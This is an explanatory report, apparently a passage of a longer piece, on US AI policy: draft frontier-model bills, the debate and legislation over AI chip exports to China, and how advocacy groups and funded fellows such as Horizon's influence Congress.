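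The June draft would also have required Alder to be open about its safety practices and submit to audits. It did not include the licensed verifiers that came later, and it would have allowed Alder 15 days to report an incident.

The **Hawley–Blumenthal bill** would instead require Alder to give the Energy Department information about the model and take part in the department's tests before release. If Alder released the model ten days early without doing this, it would owe at least $10 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would owe at most $10 million for breaching a single transparency or verification duty for ten days.

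If the **Senate outline** became law, Alder would have to take reasonable care and be ready to prove it whenever the Commerce Secretary asked, so a cautious company would keep detailed records of its own tests. Alder might also have to let government testers in, but it might not have to file anything.

**Anthropic's draft** would let Alder use an evaluator that no agency had licensed. Alder could then go ahead unless the government convinced a court that catastrophe was imminent.

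The result changes if Alder has spent its investors' $12 billion on research but has no revenue yet. The June draft would not have covered it. Under the FRONTIER Act it would drop to the lowest tier, where it would have to publish a report on the model and disclose incidents but would need no safety plan, audit or verifier, despite having spent as much as one of the largest developers. Its obligations under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not change, because that bill counts only the computing power that went into the model.

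## What do the groups want done about AI chip exports to China?

The groups split differently over chip exports than over model regulation. Some conservative organisations that prefer light rules for AI developers want strict export rules for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. OpenAI and Google belong to a trade association that lobbies against those export rules. Congress has made more progress on chip rules than on rules for frontier models. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill with three measures on chips and the machines that make them.

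### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which AI chips need a licence for sale to China and which applications to approve. It mainly uses two measures. Total processing performance combines the number of operations a chip does per second with the length of the numbers it handles. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip moves data in and out of its memory.

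Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications to export advanced AI chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the Compute Law Blog. The change made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200, the best chip of its previous generation, in China. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, a speaker said the H200 was nine times above the earlier limit and six times better than the best chip then available in China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are still barred from sale there.

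The licences require the exporter to certify that there is enough supply in the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and an independent laboratory to test every shipment. The buyer must keep banned users from reaching the chips over the internet. There is also a cap on volume, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, and a 25% tariff. Teo writes in *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* that many people see the tariff as an indirect way to collect the share of China revenue that the administration had demanded, because US law does not allow a tax on exports.

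Chips also reach China illegally. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers bring computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. A subsidiary in Malaysia can buy them, or a laboratory in Beijing can rent time on them in a data centre abroad. Since 2023, BIS has required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance confirming that this requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Companies had reason to be unsure, because NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the best American chips may have been going to Chinese subsidiaries abroad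 for almost a year.

### The case for tighter controls

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank from the progress movement, makes the case for restricting chip exports in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). China has more new science and engineering PhDs than the United States, generates several times as much electricity and has the same access to public internet data. DeepSeek has shown it can match American developers' efficiency. But China is short of chips, and its technology companies repeatedly describe this shortage as their biggest bottleneck. If that is right, a government that wants to stay ahead should guard its chips more closely than anything else.

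The United States can do this because it and its partners control most of the supply chain. Three American companies account for over 75% of advanced chip design, and Taiwan's TSMC makes 80–90% of the most advanced chips, according to American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*. American Compass is a conservative think tank that favours active industrial policy.

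In October 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent the Trump administration a memo opposing exports of Blackwell chips to China, which it said "would trade away America's technological edge". ARI also argues that American companies need the chips. In September 2025, it told Congress that more shipments to China mean longer waits for American buyers, because the versions made for China use the same scarce memory, substrates and packaging lines as the best chips.

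The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund focus on enforcing the existing limits. ARI and IAPS have both received money from Coefficient Giving, but so have groups with other priorities, and American Compass reached much the same position through economic nationalism.

People who fear superintelligence have another reason to want governments to track chips. A treaty to stop dangerous training runs, such as the one MIRI drafted, would depend on it. Some supporters of tracking therefore have motives beyond competition with China. Those motives can conflict with the case for competition, because an argument for keeping America's lead can easily become an argument for American companies to go faster.

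### The case for selling more

Chip makers reply that the controls cost American companies revenue and push China to build its own industry. Mario Ottero of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, made both arguments in the Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026). Leading American chip designers earn roughly two-thirds of their revenue abroad, and that money pays for research. Nvidia alone spent more than $12 billion on research and development in 2025. Ottero added that China responded to earlier US export restrictions by backing domestic alternatives.

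The revenue argument is weak as it stands, because most of the world outside the United States is not China. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Ottero also pointed out that Chinese regulators have strongly discouraged companies from buying foreign chips. If Beijing is keeping American chips out anyway, US export controls cost Nvidia less than the argument implies.

Ottero's point about other customers is better. A government in Europe or Asia that sees Washington cut off one buyer may worry about its own supply. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose 80 member companies include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee in June. *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026) cites a European proposal that grew out of fears of an American "kill switch". Flynn also argued that Congress should give BIS more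 staff and money rather than write technical limits into law for years ahead, because Congress cannot foresee how chips will change.

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, takes a position between the two camps. Its August 2025 letter proposed a "rolling technical threshold" for chip sales, tied to what China can make for itself. Sales near that level would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware without giving them chips much better than they could build. The committee warned that selling even moderately better chips would hurt American cloud companies and AI laboratories, which compete with the Chinese buyers. Chip designers and AI developers therefore have different interests in this dispute, even when they belong to the same trade association.

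### How much would one sale change the gap?

IFP's 2025 report estimated what would happen if the United States let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. The B30A would have had half the performance of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, at about half the price, so a buyer could largely make up the difference by connecting twice as many. IFP calculated that a Chinese laboratory would pay only about 20% more than an American one for a training cluster with the same computing power.

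The estimate counts new chips in 2026, with every model converted into the equivalent number of B300s. IFP assumed that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents and Chinese companies 167,000. It also assumed that 75% of the American chips not sold to China would go to customers in the United States and 25% to customers in partner countries.

With no exports and no smuggling, American customers would get 75% of 6.89 million, or about 5.17 million. China would have only its own 167,000, giving the US a 31-fold advantage.

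For the export case, IFP assumed that Chinese buyers would take 26% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, which was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls began in 2022. These 1.1 million or so chips would bring China's total to roughly 1.3 million. If factories could make extra chips to meet the new demand, American customers would still get 5.17 million, and the advantage would fall to fourfold.

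| Case for 2026 | New chips in the US | New chips in China | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 5.17 million | 0.17 million | 31× |
| No exports, 4% smuggled, factories make extra chips | 5.17 million | 0.44 million | 11.7× |
| No exports, 4% smuggled, factories cannot make extra chips | 4.96 million | 0.44 million | 11.2× |
| Nvidia sells the B30A, factories make extra chips | 5.17 million | about 1.3 million | 4.0× |

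If factories could not make more chips, every chip sold to China would leave one fewer for everyone else, and the same calculation gives an advantage of about 3.4. In IFP's most extreme case, China is slightly ahead, by 1.1 to 1. With output fixed, Chinese buyers would need to take about 44% of the chips American companies make to reach that ratio.

The drop from 31 to four overstates the effect of the sale, because the figure of 31 is based on perfect enforcement, and IFP itself expected smuggling where enforcement was poor. In its smuggling case, the American advantage starts at 11.7, and legal sales would reduce it by a factor of about three, which is still a large change for one licensing decision.

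The assumption about demand matters even more, and events in 2026 partly test it. The administration allowed the H200 into China, yet H200 sales there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). If Chinese buyers took 1% of American output on top of the smuggled 4%, the advantage would be about ten-fold, not much lower than with smuggling alone. However, the H200 is an older chip, and its sales were subject to a tariff and a cap. Nvidia also made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, Faisal reported, though it no longer sells the H200 there.

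IFP's calculation may also understate China's position. IFP counts chips by location, so computing power that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is not included in China's total. The calculation also covers only one year's new chips. IFP put the American advantage in existing AI supercomputers at about five-fold in late 2025.

Supporters of sales mostly base their objections on long-term effects. They say that each chip Nvidia sells in China is one that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, does not sell, so exports now would leave China with a weaker chip industry later. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warned that blocking sales could let China pull ahead, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*.

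IFP replied that Huawei is short of factories rather than customers. It cited forecasts that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 1–2% of American output. It also used estimates that 80–95% of Huawei's AI chips come out defective, compared with 20–40% of Blackwell chips. On this account, Huawei already sells everything it can make, so it would lose little if a competitor entered the market. IFP added that Beijing would reserve some customers for Huawei whatever Washington did.

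This is convincing for 2026 but less so for 2030, because a guaranteed market gives investors a reason to build factories. For the longer term, IFP proposes denying China the machines for making chips, above all lithography tools that print circuits with deep ultraviolet light. But a Dutch company, ASML, supplies such tools, so the plan needs allies to agree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) pointed out that the government has never settled what the controls should achieve or how to measure success. Widening the US lead in computing power next year may require a different decision about the same chip than weakening China's chip industry over ten years.

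The White House decided against allowing B30A exports to China in November 2025, weeks after IFP's report and ARI's memo. Two months later, BIS made it possible to export the H200 there.

### The GAIN AI Act

Supporters of controls want Congress to act partly because the executive branch keeps changing its policy. In April 2025 ARI wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to restrict the H20, an earlier Nvidia chip for China, after Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth, as MacKenzie wrote in *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports*. Commerce confirmed a licence requirement the next Tuesday, only a few days later, so the letter had very little time to affect the decision. MacKenzie welcomed the requirement in *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*. The administration then let the sales resume that summer in return for a 15% cut, according to Domino Theory's *Why Nvidia’s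 B30A Could Destroy the U.S.’s AI Advantage*. ARI's president, Brad Carson, and Oren Cass of American Compass signed a joint letter asking the administration to reverse course.

The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers fill orders from American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern". The Senate included it in the defence authorisation bill it passed on 9 October 2025. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House committee on China, introduced a House version on 30 October (Bloomberg Law, *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks*, 2025). Hours earlier, Trump had said he had discussed Nvidia's chips with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

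ARI campaigned for the bill with two letters. The first, in September, made the argument about scarce supply. The second, in the week of Trump's meeting with Xi, came from a coalition that included Cass and several former national security officials. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* lists Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Chris McGuire, who had worked on the National Security Council, among the signers. ARI's announcement of the letter also quoted Huang's remark on an earnings call that "everything's sold out".

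Nvidia, the bill's main opponent, had support from an established institute. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared the bill to the Biden administration's diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that Trump cancelled in May 2025 before it took effect. The comparison highlights the burden on exporters but fits less well on scope, since the GAIN AI Act dealt with sales to a short list of rival countries.

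With White House backing, Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove the measure from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican and the bill's sponsor, later told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Part of the idea survived in a weaker form in the January 2026 licensing rule. Exporters must certify that American supply is sufficient, but BIS judges the certificate and can change the rule.

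### The Chip Security Act

To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere they should not. Exporters would have to report chips that buyers had diverted or tampered with. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March 2026.

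The CAIS Action Fund endorsed the bill that month. In 2025, IFP had cited it as an example of the enforcement needed to stop smuggling altogether. IFP estimates that ending smuggling would raise the advantage from 11-fold to 31-fold, so on its assumptions effective tracking could matter as much as a decision about which chips to sell.

ITI has opposed the bill in testimony and letters. Flynn accepted that companies sometimes have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location, but said a government mandate would make foreign buyers suspicious. In September, ITI and other industry groups asked congressional leaders to keep the measure out of the defence bill. Roll Call described Anthropic as the notable exception among the large AI companies. Anthropic does not sell chips and competes with Chinese laboratories that want them, so its position fits its commercial interest as well as its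 stated concern about safety.

Tracking may also be easier to require than to do well. The House text lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" inspections, and gives it up to a year to impose them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that smugglers can move chips before an inspection they expect. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection requires little, and nuclear inspectors arrive unannounced for the same reason.

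On 30 November, Nvidia said it would make cloud customers outside the United States adopt software that can track its processors for government audits. The announcement weakens the industry's claim that tracking would drive buyers away, though a company under heavy political pressure may accept costs it would normally avoid.

### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would treat sales of advanced chips somewhat like sales of weapons, giving Congress 30 days to block a licence before it took effect. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, got the bill through the committee on 21 January 2026. That version would also ban all sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and several other countries for two years. Banks leads the effort in the Senate.

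Congress's veto would be hard to use if it works as it does for arms sales, where both chambers must pass a resolution of disapproval and the president can veto that resolution. Opponents of a sale therefore usually need two-thirds of each chamber. The notice period might still matter, because a company would have to defend its sale in public before making it.

The temporary ban is only somewhat stricter than the administration's position. In November 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in 12 or 24 months, once they were no longer the best, according to the Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*. The temporary ban rests on the same reasoning and differs mainly in who decides when the chips are no longer cutting-edge.

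Ottero opposed the bill on behalf of Americans for Prosperity, arguing that congressional politics would make the United States an unreliable supplier and that hearings and classified briefings already provide oversight. By August, other conservative groups, including American Compass and Heritage Action, were asking House leaders for tighter limits.

### Remote access

Export law traditionally covers shipped goods, so it is poorly suited to cases where the buyer rents a chip and never receives it. According to Introl, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would close this gap.

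From 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department requires companies to have a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang.

Huang had resigned over the scandal a week earlier, as Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia after affair scandal*. The scandal concerned his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information.

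In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, an established free-market think tank, urged Congress to do more and accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". Their argument is close to ARI's, although the two groups have little else in common.

### The December defence bill

In July 2026 senators prepared to add the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence authorisation bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment, would give allies time to bring their controls into line with America's and would apply US controls to their companies if they did not.

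IFP had called for much tighter equipment controls. ITI agreed in June that American rules achieve little while Dutch and Japanese companies can sell what American companies cannot, citing research from CSET, the Georgetown centre. But it wanted Washington to persuade its allies, and by September industry groups were lobbying against the MATCH Act. The Dutch government also objected on behalf of ASML, which has more at stake than Nvidia because it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

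All three bills had wide support before the scandal, so the scandal cannot explain how they got into the Senate's draft, though it probably helped keep them there. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment" in Congress. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. But some on the right objected. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, had urged Congress to leave out the chip measures for the sake of the American industry.

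The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) released on 8 December runs to more than 4,000 pages. It also contains a water projects act and a forestry act, which suggests that many unrelated measures depend on this one bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill includes all three chip measures.

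McGuire, who had signed ARI's letter a year earlier, said that the bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The November rule already does something similar, but the department could withdraw that rule, which it could not do with a statute. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the work.

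The House could vote within days of the text's release. Until both chambers pass the text and the president signs it, the measures could still fail, as the GAIN AI Act did.

### Unusual allies

New groups and established institutes are on both sides of the debate over tighter export controls. Supporters include ARI, which has roots in effective altruism; the pro-growth IFP; the economic nationalists of American Compass; and scholars at the American Enterprise Institute. In Congress, they include Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a conservative Republican. Opponents include chip companies and Americans for Prosperity, and a commentator at CSIS opposes the GAIN AI Act.

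The coalition is possible because its members don't have to agree about AI. The Foundation for American Innovation likes the FRONTIER Act because it leaves most AI companies alone, while ARI wants binding safety standards, but both can support keeping the best chips from China. A member of Congress who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe can still vote for chip controls as an ordinary measure against a rival country. There is no comparable argument for requiring American developers to undergo safety tests.

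The groups' agreement might not last if the United States and China began to negotiate limits on dangerous AI. Groups that fear superintelligence might support offering China chips in exchange for inspections, but those that want to beat China would have little reason to accept that trade.

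## How do the groups reach members of Congress and their staff?

ARI published its letters on chip exports and the names of the people who signed them. Most of the groups' other contact with Congress is harder to see because it happens in staff meetings with no public record, or through experts whose salaries an outside organisation pays.

Groups usually approach staff first, and few staff specialise in AI. Irwin reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (2026) that in October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. An aide typically handles AI alongside several other subjects and relies on briefings from committee staff. Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, was about to hire the first full-time AI specialist. Until then, his office had good reason to listen to outsiders, because none of his committees handles major AI legislation.

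### Registered lobbying

A group that wants to lobby openly hires its own lobbyist or pays a firm, registers, and reports its costs every quarter. ARI spent $2.81 million on federal lobbying between April 2024 and early 2026, according to Legis1, a political data service. It paid $600,000 to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, $240,000 to Mindset Advocacy and $140,000 to Navigators Global. Those fees total $980,000, so most of the spending probably went to ARI's own staff. On 9 January 2026, ARI hired a fourth firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies.

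Companies spend far more on lobbying. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). ARI's total for nearly two years was about 2% of that. The comparison is rough because lobbyists don't have to divide their costs by subject, so a company's total can include work on taxes or trade.

Lobbying filings list the lobbyists and the bills. ARI's, for example, covered the TAKE IT DOWN Act and H.R. 1, the budget bill from which the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws. But lobbyists don't have to report which members they met or what they asked for. The filings are also a poor way to compare the camps, because the CAIS Action Fund and the AI Policy Network lobby openly, while researchers at a free-market charity may brief the same offices without having to register.

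### Briefings and draft text

A briefing often begins with an email to the aide who covers AI. A researcher brings a short memo, explains the issue and answers questions over the following weeks. If the member wants a bill, the researcher may suggest wording. This work mainly requires staff time. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held more than 400 such meetings in two years and still found no sponsor for its model bill.

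Neither chamber of Congress publishes a log of meetings with these groups, so the public learns about a draft bill only if the group releases it or someone leaks it. CAIP published its own bill, but Anthropic's became public only through a leak. Without the leak, a sponsor might have introduced Anthropic's bill with the wording on state laws that the company later promised to change.

Established institutions also brief Congress, and they have their own interests. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, runs an AI boot camp for Congress. In its 2026 booklet, the institute told participants that American leadership in AI requires "sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem", which would benefit Stanford.

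Privately sponsored trips are easier to trace than briefings in congressional offices, for which groups file no comparable report. A 2025 travel filing with the House Clerk lists several hundred members and aides whom one sponsor invited. According to the filing, the sponsor chose offices with a role in technology policy or an interest in innovation.

### Testimony

Testimony is the most public of these routes and among the cheapest. When Brad Carson of ARI testified on Section 230 in March 2026, anyone could read his argument and check it for mistakes. Committee staff pick the witnesses, often after talking to interested groups.

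Witnesses may also have a stake in the subject. On 29 April 2021, Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, which runs a congressional fellowship, advised a House committee on how to improve such fellowships (Moore, 2021, *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*). Moore disclosed this role at the start, but the rules don't require witnesses to name their private donors, and the public rarely learns who suggested a witness or supplied a member's questions.

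Testifying can also attract unwelcome attention. On 21 November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz sent the Justice Department a letter asking whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, had registered as a foreign agent, FedScoop reported. Cruz cited its appearance at a Senate forum on AI and its public comments on American policy. He alleged that the centre had not registered, but did not establish that it had to.

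### Opinion polls

Groups that use polls write the questions, pay a firm to ask them, and send the results to reporters and congressional offices. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) built its work around this method. Its base budget for 2026 is under $4 million and also covers other work, so a fairly small group can afford regular polling.

Poll results depend heavily on the wording of the question. The same voter could reasonably answer yes to "Should companies have to test dangerous AI models before releasing them?" and no to "Should the government be able to delay new AI products, even if China releases its own first?" The first question mentions a danger but no drawback to regulation, while the second mentions a drawback but no danger.

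This makes it risky to compare headline figures. A larger share of Republicans supported government safety testing in the Future of Life Institute's poll than told Annenberg researchers that the government had regulated AI too little. The two results don't contradict each other, because a voter can support testing in principle without thinking there has been too little regulation. Neither poll shows whether the issue would change anyone's vote, which is what members of Congress most want to know.

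A careful aide would ask for a poll's full questionnaire, including the order of the questions. Even then, a group can withhold other polls whose results don't help its case.

### How Horizon selects, pays and places fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity, trains experts in AI and biotechnology and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot helped set up CSET, the Georgetown centre, and recruited its staff in 2019. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many applicants knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. According to a Horizon job advertisement, more than 80 fellows took up full-time placements between 2022 and early 2026, and Horizon was preparing another 35.

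Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows. The process takes about a year:

1. Applicants answer written questions by the end of August, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. They need expertise in a technology but no policy experience.
2. From January to March, the chosen fellows train part-time and remotely. They learn how the government works and how to write memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field.
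3. In April and May, fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive several offers.
4. In the summer, they start full-time work. Horizon pays them, and the host directs and supervises what they do.

Horizon's junior fellows can work only at think tanks, for six months. Its other fellows choose to work in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank for a year, with a possible second year. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

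Horizon's standard salary for fellows in 2027 is $130,000, up from $105,000 in 2023. Horizon also provides $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for training, so each fellow costs it about $150,000 a year. The host office pays no salary. At that rate, thirty-five fellows would cost Horizon $5.25 million a year, nearly twice what ARI spent on lobbying in two years.

Open Philanthropy started the fellowship as its own project and gave almost $3 million for the first class. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. This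 later money is harder to trace because both organizations manage accounts for other donors and need not disclose whose money they passed on.

Horizon takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, and Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon turns away donors who want to influence particular policies. It recruits partly through effective altruism, whose main website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". It also works with organisations outside the movement. Harvard University (2026) advertised a workshop that Horizon ran with the Foundation for American Innovation, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has taken Horizon fellows.

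### What Politico and the Examiner found

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to develop AI legislation. Each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a related subject, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

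Lazzaro called this influence covert, which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy named early fellows and their offices on its website. One of them, Max Katz, had worked for the chip company Nvidia before joining Heinrich's staff. Anyone who knew where to look could find the fellows, but someone meeting an aide in a Senate office would have had no obvious reason to ask who paid the aide's salary.

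Zwetsloot replied to the criticism in the Chronicle that November, saying that Horizon had a "really hands-off relationship" with Open Philanthropy and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. On fellows from AI companies, Zwetsloot said some former employees are quite critical of the companies they left.

Two years later, the Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It looked for signs that fellows had advanced causes popular with effective altruists, especially export controls, and found two in Horizon's own profiles. One fellow had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied the controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security.

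The Examiner's most important example was Jim Banks, the Indiana senator who introduced the GAIN AI Act after hosting a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, Banks's office and Elizabeth Warren's also wrote joint letters about Nvidia and China. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The timing alone can't settle that question, because a senator who already wants tighter controls might choose a fellow who can help write them.

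The fellowship could still have mattered in that case, because an office with an extra expert at no cost can draft bills and letters it would otherwise have had no time for. The donor then gets more of the work that the senator already wanted done.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and accused the AI industry of inserting staffers into Congress to write its own rules. The accusation against industry fits Horizon poorly, since its main donors are philanthropists and export controls cost Nvidia sales. The criticism is stronger as an objection to any donor who pays public staff to work on a subject the donor cares about. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective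 altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation.

### The documents on Biden's staff

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, drawing on evidence obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. It reported that Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Buchanan later played a leading part in restricting chip exports to China.

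Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost rather than CSET's donors. This is an important difference from a Horizon fellowship. Lazzaro and the Examiner also cite the 1970 law to explain fellows in Congress, but it deals mainly with executive agencies, and the House and Senate have their own rules.

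The Examiner was concerned about connections. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic later supported the export controls. But Anthropic was a new company when Buchanan joined the White House, and the letter the Examiner cites as evidence of Anthropic's support dates from 2025. The documents show who hired Buchanan and how, but they don't show that a donor or Anthropic asked for anything. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

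Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

In July 2024, Ted Cruz wrote to four agencies to ask whether staff on outside payrolls were carrying out Biden's executive order on AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he was suspicious because the White House said the agencies had completed every required action, although they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. His letter to the National Science Foundation cited Politico's article on Open Philanthropy (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

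Demand for outside experts continued under Trump. In 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service launched a fast-track fellowship, announced in *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, to move experienced specialists into federal offices. That same year, several of Trump's officials attacked effective altruism by name.

### How unusual is Horizon?

Congress has used outside fellows for decades, and it is not new for a foundation to pay for staff in its own field. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists many programmes, including one from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, for people who work on health policy.

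Other technology fellows do much the same work as Horizon's. A student who spent a summer with Senator John Hickenlooper wrote memos on export controls and briefed him on AI and copyright, according to Stanford University's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy*. TechCongress, which trains technologists for Congress, sent 15 fellows there in 2026. One works on chip export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, which lists every fellow's office and subjects.

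People from technology companies also join congressional offices through older programmes. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI fellows in the Senate, some of whom had worked at Microsoft, Meta or Google. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists Heinrich and Rounds among the hosts, so both senators had a fellow from this programme as well as one funded by Open Philanthropy. Wood (2025) reported that the programme chose six people from more than 230 candidates for 2025–26.

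Horizon pays its fellows much more than comparable programmes do, based on figures from its own call for applications, TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* and the American Political Science Association's *Prospective Fellow Resources*.

| Fellowship | Pay | Where fellows work |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior | $78,000 a year | Think tanks |
| Horizon, standard | $130,000 a year | Congress, agencies, think tanks |
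| Horizon, senior | $190,000 a year or more | Congress, agencies, think tanks |
| TechCongress, early-career | $73,500 a year | Congress |
| TechCongress, mid-career | $96,720 a year | Congress |
| APSA | $66,000 for 9.5 months (about $83,000 a year) | Congress |

An engineer with four years' experience could earn over 75% more from Horizon than from TechCongress. Zwetsloot argued in 2023 that such a programme should not pay so much that it attracts people who would later refuse a government salary. The new senior rate makes it harder to avoid attracting them, though it may also be the only way to recruit someone with twelve years in the industry.

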